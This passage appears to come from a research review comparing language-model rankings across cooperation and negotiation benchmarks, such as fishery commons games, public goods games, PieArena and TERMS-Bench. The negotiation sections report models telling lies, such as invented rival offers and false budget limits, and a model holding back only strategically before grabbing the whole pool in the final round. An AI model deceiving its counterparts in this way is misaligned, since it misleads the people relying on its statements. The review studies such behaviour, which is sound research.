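Claude Haiku 4.5 survived in 80% of the standard runs and in none under duress. The two GPT-5.4 models fell even further, from 100% to 0%, while Mistral Large 3 rose from seventh place to first without improving at all. Rho between the two survival columns is −0.18. With five runs per model and many ties, this figure is rough. Survival time and efficiency have fewer ties, and they give these correlations:

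| Versions compared | Survival time, no laws | Efficiency, no laws | Survival time, laws | Efficiency, laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and duress | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Standard and fatal | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Duress and fatal | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Without laws, the models rank in much the same order across the three versions, and all six correlations exceed the 0.74 needed for significance with eight models. But all three versions start with the same full lake, so a model that overfishes from the start will do badly in each. Without laws, Haiku's fish stock collapsed after fewer than three rounds in both the standard and duress versions, before the shrinking capacity could have much effect.

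Lawmaking weakens the agreement between model rankings in the standard game and the harder ones, partly because five models survived every standard round once they could make laws, which left them tied at the maximum. Haiku's survival rate in the standard game rose from 0% to 80%, which suggests that its agents could support a limit as a group even though they had not limited themselves individually.

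### When the measures disagree

GPT-5.4 Mini never over-harvested in the standard game, but its efficiency was only 70%, which is what results if each agent takes the 7 tons it needs (35 of a possible 50 in total). Qwen 3.5 122B reached 100% efficiency but over-harvested in about a third of rounds. Qwen therefore ranks first by efficiency and sixth by avoidance of over-harvesting, and GPT-5.4 Mini's ranks are the reverse. Across the eight models, rho between the two rankings is −0.14 with laws and 0.36 without. Efficiency correlates more strongly with survival time, with a rho of 0.63 with laws.

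Mistral Large 3 had the strangest result. Without laws, its lake survived every standard run and its agents never over-harvested, but on average only 1.6 of the five were still in the game at the end. The group never took more than 50 tons, so the lake refilled completely every round, but the other agents caught too little and starved. This was a perfect score for resource survival, but the model scored 0% on Rehm's measure of "intact" survival, which requires twelve rounds without any starvation.

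### Changing the institutions or the wording

Rehm ran the fatal version with three further changes. Extended reasoning raised average intact survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, which goes against the idea that reasoning generally damages cooperation. It also changed the models' ranking, with a rho of only 0.13 between survival times with and without reasoning. Qwen 3.5 Flash dropped from 10.4 rounds to 2.8.

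The other changes affected the two Qwen models in opposite ways. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, Qwen 3.5 122B achieved intact survival in 80% of runs and Flash in none. When the group began with 100 units in a common treasury, Flash achieved it in every run and 122B in none. Which model managed the commons better therefore depended on the institution.

Rehm also had the models vote on a single law that would expel one agent, and varied a note attached to the ballot. Under fatal scarcity, the models approved their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. Rehm concludes that there is "almost no stable disposition to discover." These percentages average the eight models' votes, so they show how easily the models can be steered but not whether their ranking would change.

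Shen and colleagues found that wording had uneven effects in *GovSim* itself. Their prompts described how the agents felt about one another, how much they trusted one another or how much influence they had on one another. They combined the simulation's measures into one score, with three quarters of the weight on survival and over-use. Describing relationships as positive usually led to higher scores than describing them as negative. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relationships, positive descriptions left GPT-4.1's score about the same in five-agent groups, raised Llama 3.3 70B's by as much as 41 points, and raised or lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B depending on the details. Even describing every relationship as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 three-agent comparisons. *Theory of Scene* removes the conversation and the universalization hint, so its survival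 figures are not directly comparable with the standard ones either.

### Bosses and kings

Equal power is another feature of the standard game that helps models survive. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives four copies of a model a pool of $120 that doubles after each month's withdrawals, up to its original size. Each agent can withdraw up to $30 a month, and the agents can't talk to each other. An agent's monthly payoff is a third of what it withdraws plus a quarter of what everybody leaves.

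In the unequal versions, one agent moves last and sees what the others took. A boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a king can take the whole remainder. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and can lie about it. The table gives the average number of months survived over five runs:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
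| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

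With equal power, ten of the eleven models survived every run, so this version doesn't distinguish between those ten. They include GPT-4o-mini, although it had emptied the lake in *GovSim* in a month. The payoff formula may have helped the models survive, since it gives each player an immediate return from what stays in the pool.

Only GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked about the same in the king version as in the boss version, and only DeepSeek did so when the king could also lie. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B did perfectly with a boss but collapsed in the first month with a king. The rank correlation (rho) is 0.41 between the boss and king versions, 0.27 between the boss and lying-king versions, and 0.82 between the two king versions. With eleven models, rho must be about 0.62 to be significant, so only the rankings in the two king versions, where one agent can take everything,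 clearly agree.

Even a purely selfish king would earn more over the year by holding back than by taking everything. Suppose the other three agents take $12 each, leaving $84. A king who takes it all earns 84/3 = 28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. He earns 24/3 + 60/4 = 23 every month, or 276 over the year. But the prompt only gives the formula for the current month's payoff, and within one month, each dollar the king takes earns him more than a dollar he leaves.

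Poor arithmetic does not explain the collapses. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable withdrawals correctly, but as king it took about $73 in the first month. Six models took a further test on choosing between a quick gain and a larger long-term one, and all scored at least 92%. They could evidently plan ahead when answering test questions, but several did not do so in the game.

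The most successful kings may not have been generous either. In a run that lasted to the end, GPT-4o took about $15 a month as king until month eleven, then about $75 in month twelve because, according to its written reasoning, the pool no longer needed to regenerate. Its restraint was therefore at least partly strategic, but the run still receives full credit when scored by survival time.

### Paying into a common pot and paying to punish

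In a public goods game, players add to a shared resource instead of drawing on it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds without talking. Each receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The prompt does not give them a goal. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally, so each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the player who contributed it.

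Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions receive another 20 tokens to keep or spend on one another. Spending a token on a reward gives the recipient one token, and spending it on a punishment takes away three. Sanctioning is itself a social dilemma, since each member benefits if somebody else spends tokens to discipline free-riders.

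The paper sorts the models into four types by how their contributions changed over time:

| Model | Type | Contribution (of 20) | Payoff per round | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% |
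| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | No change | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | No change | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% |

All four standard models contributed more than any reasoning model, much as in Li and Shirado's one-shot giving games. But every reasoning model is from OpenAI, and three of the five rows are o3-mini at different settings. o3-mini's contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, though its high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview. Its medium and low settings are also poor examples of free-riding because they kept giving about half their tokens whatever happened, while o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

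The ranking also depends on how success is measured. Rho between contributions and payoffs is 0.42, below the 0.70 needed for statistical significance with nine models. GPT-4o contributed less than GPT-4o-mini but earned the most of any model, because it avoided punishment entirely. Each punishment token costs the punisher one token and the target three. With high reasoning, o3-mini used nearly as many punishments as rewards and earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each player would get if everyone contributed nothing. People who played the original version of this game punished more than they rewarded, but also contributed 18.3 tokens on average. A model that rarely punishes may therefore look efficient when playing with copies of itself, where there may be little free-riding to deter, but fail to sustain cooperation with players who exploit it.

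## Negotiation and bargaining arenas

In a negotiation arena, two or more models talk until they agree on terms or give up, whereas the players in that public goods game choose numbers without speaking. If a general cooperative disposition both helps models find joint gains and makes them bargain less aggressively, the models that create the most value should take smaller shares of it.

### How PieArena scores negotiators

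Zhu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from MBA negotiation courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, and neither knows the other's payoffs or what the other would get by walking away. Four scenarios produce the main rankings:

| Scenario | Subject | Who plays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | Job offer with several issues | Two copies of one model | Joint gain |
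| Hire Talent | A similar job offer | Different models | Share taken |
| IP License | Upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve an invention | Different models | Share taken |
| Service Quote | Price of a contractor's work | Different models | Share taken |

In IP License, the inventor is optimistic about approval and the firm is not. The inventor therefore values a bonus that depends on approval at more than the firm expects it to cost, so both gain by moving money from the upfront payment to the bonus.

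The 13 models that took part had to pass a screening. Of 326 candidates, 232 responded reliably, and 149 of those walked away in all six runs of a scenario that had no acceptable deal. Of those 149, only 20 reached a valid agreement in all six runs of SnyderMed. Zhu and colleagues removed unstable models and near-duplicates from this group and added some newer models. The screening excludes models that can't follow the rules, but it also narrows the range of ability, which tends to lower correlations.

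Each model's joint gain was measured over 20 negotiations with a copy of itself. The human benchmark comes from 23 pairs of business students, who averaged 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students, and six did significantly worse.

For share taken, every model met every other six times in each role of each scenario. Each model's skill score comes from fitting this formula to the results:

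expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill of A − skill of B + speaking order + role))

The estimated skills range from 0.222 for GPT-5, the strongest model, to −0.357 for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the weakest. With that 0.579 difference, GPT-5 should get about 64% of the joint gain when they meet. The correction for role can matter almost as much. Between equally skilled models, one role in Service Quote should get about 62% of the gain. The correction for speaking order is smaller, with speaking first lowering a model's expected share from 50% to about 47%.

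### Joint gain and share taken

These are the two rankings for the models without any added software:

| Model | Joint gain (% of maximum) | Rank | Skill at taking a share | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 1 | 0.222 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 2 | −0.025 | 7 | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3 | 3 | −0.011 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 4 | 0.010 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.2 | 5 | −0.178 | 10 | 25 |
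| Grok 3 | 85.4 | 6 | −0.001 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2 | 7 | 0.130 | 2 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2 | 8 | −0.269 | 11 | 9 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4 | 9 | −0.357 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 10 | −0.066 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 11 | −0.043 | 8 | 9 |
| o4-mini (high) | 78.0 | 12 | −0.283 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 81 |

The squared rank differences add up to 202, so rho = 1 − (6 × 202) / (13 × 168) = 0.45, below the 0.56 needed for significance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for 81 of the 202 because it ranks last on joint gain but fourth on share taken. Without it, rho would be 0.65, which is significant for 12 models. The models in the middle of the share ranking are also very close. The third-ranked model should get only 52% against the ninth, and the confidence intervals of the models ranked third to ninth all overlap.

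The correlation also depends on how the scores are calculated. Ranking the models by average share instead of estimated skill moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from fourth to ninth, because the skill estimate gives less weight to Hire Talent, where shares vary widely and Flash did poorly. The published joint gains are averages over completed deals only, but Zhu and colleagues define the joint gain of a failed negotiation as zero, and including those zeros changes the ranking by joint gain.

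| How joint gain is compared with share taken | Rho |
|---|---|
| Published joint gain and skill estimate | 0.45 |
| Published joint gain and simple average share | 0.58 |
| Failed negotiations counted as zero joint gain, and skill estimate | 0.62 |
| Published joint gain and skill estimate, both with scaffolding | 0.79 |

With scaffolding, before each message the model writes private notes on the offers so far and on what the other side seems to want, then plans its tactics. This helped the weaker models most. Claude Opus 4.5's joint gain rose from 80.0% to 90.3%, while GPT-5's hardly changed, and no scaffolded model did significantly worse than the students. The order of the models stayed mostly the same, with a rho between the rankings with and without scaffolding of 0.87 for joint gain and 0.77 for share taken.

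The estimate of 0.45 is therefore the lowest of several reasonable ones. All of them are positive, which is more consistent with general capability raising both cooperation and bargaining scores than with cooperative models being softer bargainers.

### Bargaining strength in different scenarios

Models' rankings by share taken also depend on the type of negotiation. Claude Opus 4.5 is eighth overall, but first in the two multi-issue scenarios combined and eleventh in price haggling. Across the 13 models, the multi-issue and price-haggling rankings correlate at a rho of only 0.33, or 0.29 with scaffolding. Scaffolding changes the rankings less, since those with and without it correlate at 0.64 for multi-issue negotiation and 0.81 for price haggling.

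The two multi-issue scenarios don't agree well either:

| Scenarios compared, without scaffolding | Rho between shares taken |
|---|---|
| Hire Talent and IP License | 0.22 |
| IP License and Service Quote | 0.24 |
| Hire Talent and Service Quote | −0.10 |

Noise explains part of this, since the confidence intervals for single scenarios are wide, especially in Hire Talent. But the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Service Quote is far too large to be noise, and it disappears in the job offer, where Claude ranks first and GPT-5 third. GPT-5's results against people also varied. It took 60% of the joint gain in a property sale against business students. In Hire Talent, a scaffolded GPT-5 took 46% against students who had just been coached on multi-issue negotiation, a share not significantly different from half.

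Affonso found that Anthropic's models demand relatively little in the 38-game battery. Claude does the same when haggling over prices, but not in job negotiations.

A model's role can matter as much as the scenario. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of a product and a payment, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A Qwen model could therefore look like a tough negotiator as a buyer and a soft one as a seller. When the Qwen flagship sold to other companies' flagship models, it kept only 27% of the gain.

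Liang and Xu also found that a model's capability predicted how much value the two sides created together, but the company that made the model was a better predictor of which side claimed that value. The flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible gain before any penalty for delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier.

### Lying and reputation

Joint gain and share taken don't show how a model got its result, so Zhu and colleagues had other language models judge the transcripts. GPT-5 counted lies, such as an invented competing offer or a false statement about a budget limit. GPT-5.2 rated each negotiator's reputation, meaning their suitability for repeat business, from 0 to 100 by averaging scores for integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. The judges' scores correlated with the average ratings of two human annotators on 96 transcripts at 0.76 for lies and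 0.73 for reputation.

Lying was common. In the three scenarios with different models, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.34 and Grok 4 averaged 0.11. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, Zhu and colleagues tested how each side's share of the joint gain varied with its lying and reputation relative to the other side, controlling for which models were playing. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative lying was associated with a share 1.9 percentage points larger, and the same increase in relative reputation with a share 1.8 points smaller. These associations may not be causal, since a judge may give a lower reputation rating to a negotiator who has pushed hard for a good deal.

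When whole models are compared, those that lied more in the multi-issue scenarios tended to have better reputations (rho = 0.86). Models with better reputations also tended to get larger shares (rho = 0.68), the opposite of the pattern found when the models are held constant. The likely reason is that the two judges saw different information. The lie judge could check claims against each side's private instructions, while the reputation judge saw only the conversation, in which a fluent lie about a rival offer looks like useful information. The reputation score may therefore mostly reflect articulate, considerate conversation, at which stronger models are better.

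How often a model lied also depended on the scenario. OpenAI's o4-mini told 0.06 lies per message in multi-issue negotiations and 0.47 in price haggling, while Gemini 3 Pro told 0.48 and 0.24. Model rankings by lying rate correlate only weakly between the two scenarios (rho of about 0.22). Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling encourages bluffing because the other side can't check claims about costs or competing quotes.

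### When nearly every model makes a deal

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the share of negotiations that end in agreement no longer separates recent models. In price bargaining, this share measures value creation, since any price between the buyer's and seller's limits realizes the whole joint gain.

TERMS-Bench has a model haggle over a price with a computer program. The program has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules determine its offers and when it accepts, and GPT-5.2 only puts the program's decisions into words. All 13 models faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences between partners can't affect the ranking. A third of the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept, and the models almost never agreed to a deal in those.

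The surplus score is the model's share of the gain, counting a failed negotiation as zero. These are six of the models and one simple program for comparison:

| Negotiator | Deals when one was possible | Surplus score | Share when a deal was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 0.535 |
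| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.363 |
| Program that concedes 30% each round | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Every model except GPT-4o mini, which is older and smaller, closed at least 95% of the possible deals. Among those that closed at least 97%, surplus scores ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. If a seller would accept no less than 80 and a buyer would pay no more than 100, those scores correspond to the buyer paying about 90 and about 86. ByteDance's Doubao made the most deals of any model but had the lowest surplus score of the 12 newer models.

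Across those 12 models, rho between deal rate and surplus is −0.21. Adding GPT-4o mini raises it to 0.05, and neither value is significant. The ranking by surplus was stable when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with ones based on Amazon products, with a correlation of 0.90 across 11 models. The program the models negotiated against followed the same rules in both versions, so this agreement is evidence of reliability more than of validity.

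The benchmark can also show how models respond to a partner's tone, because the program's messages hint at its stance in some versions and not in others. All 13 models earned less with the hints, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 had the largest drop, 0.063. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much after warm messages and reacting badly to pressure. In price bargaining, conceding to a friendly partner only moves money from one side to the other, though it may look cooperative in a transcript.

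Models that concede readily don't necessarily make more deals, either. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models play 15,000 price negotiations against one another. The model with the largest share of the gain also had the highest deal rate. It opened with an extreme price and then conceded gradually. The most accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer.

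Even within a single model, one of the two scores can rise while the other falls. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on example negotiations, the models roughly doubled their share of the gain but made fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reversed some of the increase in share.

### Six parties and five games

With more than two parties, an agreement can leave somebody out. In 2024, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a benchmark based on "scoreable games", which are used to teach negotiation. Six copies of a model play parties to a construction project, such as a developer and an environmental group. They discuss five issues for 24 rounds, and then the lead party proposes a final deal. Each party has a minimum acceptable score, and the deal passes if it meets the minimum for at least five of the six parties, including two that have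 a veto.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested whether the benchmark allows an objective comparison of models. They concluded that the evidence doesn't support this claim, mainly because the results varied between games. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a passing deal, with the GPT-4 figures taken from the original study:

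| Game | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81 | 85 | 80 | 55 |
| Base, reworded | 86 | 95 | 60 | 55 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 80 | 25 | 35 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 80 | 0 | 55 |

Mistral Small nearly matches GPT-4 in the base game but never reaches a passing deal in Game 3. The newly tested models had 20 runs per game, which is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for that drop, but not enough to rule it out for Mistral's ten-point lead over Qwen in Game 2. The models' overall order is more stable across games than Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' conclusion suggests. GPT-4 always ranks first or second, GPT-4o mini always ranks third or fourth, and the average rho over the ten pairs of games is 0.58. Four models are too few for any of these correlations to be statistically significant.

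The games are also less varied than they look. All five are about construction, as were ten new ones that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt. If models rank differently across games this similar, their rankings would be unlikely to be more consistent across negotiations in general.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also warned that the choice of prompt could determine which model wins. They tested all 16 combinations of four optional prompt components, such as an instruction to consider the other parties' preferences. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. Qwen was therefore ahead with every prompt, though the size of its lead depended heavily on which one was used.

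Changing the definition of success affects the ranking more. If a deal must satisfy all six parties, GPT-4o mini did at least as well as Qwen in all 16 combinations. In the base game, 85% of Qwen's runs ended in a passing deal, but every one of those deals left one party below its minimum. A model that often reaches passing deals does not necessarily reach many that satisfy all six parties. Across the 14 models that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran on the base game, rho between the two success rates is 0.34, which is not significant.

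Success rates also depend on the instructions. By default, the parties are instructed to be cooperative and prioritize reaching a deal. When all six were instructed to be greedy instead, Qwen's success rate fell from 85% to 15%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 55% to 50%. Qwen may be better at following instructions, in which case its high score in the standard game partly measures how well it follows the instruction to cooperate.

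### Which score measures cooperation?

The share a model takes is a poor measure of cooperation, even if taking less counts as more cooperative. Reversing *PieArena*'s ranking would make ERNIE 4.5, which comes last, the most cooperative model. But 5% of its agreements left a party worse off than walking away, and it failed to reach a verified agreement in about a fifth of its negotiations.

Deal rate has a similar problem, because a program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each round reaches deals as often as the best models. For the six-party games, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the previous proposal, one issue at a time, until it meets that party's minimum score. The program found deals acceptable to all six parties in 47% of base games, compared with 33% for GPT-4, even though each step serves only the party making it.

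Joint gain is arguably a better measure of cooperation, though it measures skill at cooperating rather than willingness to cooperate. The planning step in Zhu and colleagues' scaffolding instructs the model to get as much value as possible for itself by conceding issues that matter little to it in exchange for issues that matter more. Yet with the full scaffolding, half of the 12 models tested created significantly more joint value.

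Fairness can also be part of the score. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) rates price negotiations by a normalized Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains:

score = 4 × (buyer's limit − price) × (price − seller's limit) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)²

If the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 80, a price of 90 scores 1, a price of 95 scores 0.75, and failing to agree scores 0. The formula rewards both reaching a deal and splitting the gain evenly. However, a price of 85 also scores 0.75, so a seller who gives away most of the gain gets the same score as one who takes most of it. The score may therefore be a poor measure of either negotiator's generosity.

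Honesty is the closest of these measures to cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma. Lying went with a larger share, so a model that tells the truth probably gives something up, and its partner can decide using accurate information. Yet Grok 3 Mini, which lied least in both kinds of negotiation, had the lowest reputation score in both. It may have been honest, or it may just have said little that the judge could check.

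## Rankings compared across separately published suites

Games in one battery share prompts and scoring, which can make their rankings agree. Agreement between suites built by different researchers would therefore be better evidence of a general cooperative disposition. The closest published comparison covers manipulation rather than cooperation. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Zaman and colleagues tested six models in six environments and found an average rank correlation (rho) of 0.055 between the environments. They concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. All six environments belonged to one framework, so differences between research teams are unlikely to explain the low agreement.

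For cooperation, the published tables are enough for a rough comparison. A reader can re-rank the models that two suites share and calculate the rank correlation (rho), but most suites share very few models.

### Five models in Affonso's battery and PieArena

Affonso and Zhu et al. both tested the five models below. Joint gain is what two copies of a model gained together, as a percentage of the largest possible gain. The share score is the model's estimated skill at claiming value from other models. Each d² is the squared difference between a negotiation rank and the cooperation rank.

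| Model | Cooperation rate | Rank | Joint gain | Rank | d² | Share score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 1 | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | −0.043 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 2 | 82.2% | 2 | 0 | −0.269 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 3 | 95.3% | 1 | 4 | −0.025 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 4 | 80.5% | 3 | 1 | −0.066 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 5 | 75.4% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

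For joint gain, the squared rank differences add up to 14, so rho = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.30. For share taken, they add up to 30, so rho = 1 − (6 × 30) / (5 × 24) = −0.50. Taken at face value, the more cooperative models create a little more value and claim less of it. We would expect this pattern if one disposition both helped models find joint gains and made them bargain less aggressively.

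Five models are too few to establish whether rankings agree across suites. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 41 would give a rho of 0.30 or more, and 54 would give a rho of either 0.50 or more or −0.50 or less. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a large influence on both results. Without it, rho falls from 0.30 to −0.40 for joint gain and rises from −0.50 to 0 for share taken. The results are also sensitive to the order of the two Claude models, whose cooperation rates are only 1.4 points apart, with confidence intervals about 13 to 16 points wide. Swapping these two models changes rho to 0.50 for joint gain and −0.70 for share taken. Giving equal weight to moves after cooperation and moves after defection, to reduce the influence of the opponents, swaps the two models and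 leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

The result for share taken also depends on which of Zhu and colleagues' tables supplies the scores:

| Measure of share taken | Rho with cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Estimated skill, all scenarios | −0.50 |
| Average share, all scenarios | 0.60 |
| Estimated skill, multi-issue negotiations | 0.30 |
| Estimated skill, price haggling | −0.80 |

The correlation of −0.80 is not statistically significant and is the most extreme of four attempts. The estimate for joint gain is steadier, and it rises to 0.50 if failed negotiations count as zero.

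Rank correlations are still imprecise with somewhat larger samples. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which collects published rank correlations for AI agents, includes one with 13 cases and a rho of −0.13. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be anything from a fairly strong reversal to moderate agreement.

### Smaller overlaps with other suites

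Affonso's battery covers more models than most suites, so the table uses it as the reference point. Its cooperation rates are compared with scores from other suites that tested three or four of the same models.

| Other suite | Shared models | Score compared | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERMS-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Surplus in price bargaining | 0.20 |
| Yadav and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini | Tasks completed | −0.40 |
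| Yadav and colleagues | The same four | Tasks completed when software asks | 0.20 |
| Yadav and colleagues | The same four | Requests answered | 0.80 |
| Rehm's fishery | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Efficiency, standard version with laws | 1.00 |
| Li and Shirado | DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cooperation in single prisoner's dilemmas | −1.00 |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B | Public goods contributions | −0.50 |

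With three untied models, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so it looks substantial even when the rankings are unrelated. Unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six and be exactly reversed equally often. The match with Rehm's fishery is therefore weak evidence, although the three models also rank in the same order in his duress version.

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 appear in both the reproduction of *GovSim* and Affonso, but they rank in opposite order. In the fishing game, DeepSeek-V3's fish stock lasted all twelve months, while GPT-4o-mini's collapsed in the first. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (50.3% against 31.0%). This reversal would make sense if the fishing game mainly tests whether a model can work out a sustainable catch.

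In the comparison with TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the four models on both cooperation and surplus, the amount a model kept for itself in price bargaining. This counts against the idea that cooperative models bargain softly, though the bargaining partner was a program that followed fixed rules. GPT-4o mini lowers the correlation because it ranks second on cooperation but last on surplus, having closed only about half of the possible deals.

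Two suites that list the same model names may still have run those models with different settings. Zhang and colleagues set reasoning effort to the highest level where they could and turned off random sampling, so that each model gave its most likely answer. Affonso left sampling on and tested most models without extended reasoning.

The three results from Yadav and colleagues' game show the risk of choosing a measure after seeing the data. Answering requests and completing tasks when software makes the requests both seem to measure willingness to help, but the rho between them is only 0.43 across the study's eight models. Much of the disagreement comes from OpenAI's o3-mini, which ranks second on the first measure and seventh on the other. Among the four shared models, the only consistent result is that GPT-5 mini comes last in Affonso's battery and on both measures of willingness.

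*CoopEval* and Affonso both test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The two models' order reverses in *CoopEval*'s repeated games, but their average payoffs there, 0.62 and 0.65, are too close to separate. *CoopEval* and *PieArena* both test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. When players in *CoopEval* could sign contracts, Claude earned 0.56 and GPT-5.2 earned 0.83, and Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude can be "overly nice" in this setting. Claude also took a smaller share than GPT-5.2 in *PieArena*. But when players in *CoopEval* could use a mediator, Claude earned more than GPT-5.2, so whether the two suites agree depends on the mechanism.

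*CoopEval* also included a stag hunt as a check, and GPT-5.2 often failed to hunt the stag, as it did in Cobben and colleagues' high-stakes stories. *CoopEval* presented only the payoffs, without a story, so GPT-5.2's tendency to play safe in stag hunts seems to carry over between formats. The tendency doesn't extend to the prisoner's dilemmas in Cobben and colleagues' stories, where GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome about twice as often as in the stag hunts.

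### Disagreements too large to be noise

Some models behave so differently from one suite to another that the size of the gap is more informative than any correlation. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's single prisoner's dilemmas but in only 8.3% of moves in Affonso's cooperation games. The opponents' behavior can't explain this gap, because the model cooperated in only 12.8% of Affonso's first rounds, before any opponent had moved.

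Strategy can't explain the gap either. A selfish player has more reason to cooperate at the start of ten rounds than in a single game, but Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated more in the single game. Affonso's rate covers ten different games, so part of the gap may come from the mix of games. The wording may also contribute, because Li and Shirado gave the model points to keep or give away, while Affonso described the payoffs for each combination of moves. A model could easily treat the first as a question about generosity and the second as a puzzle with a correct answer.

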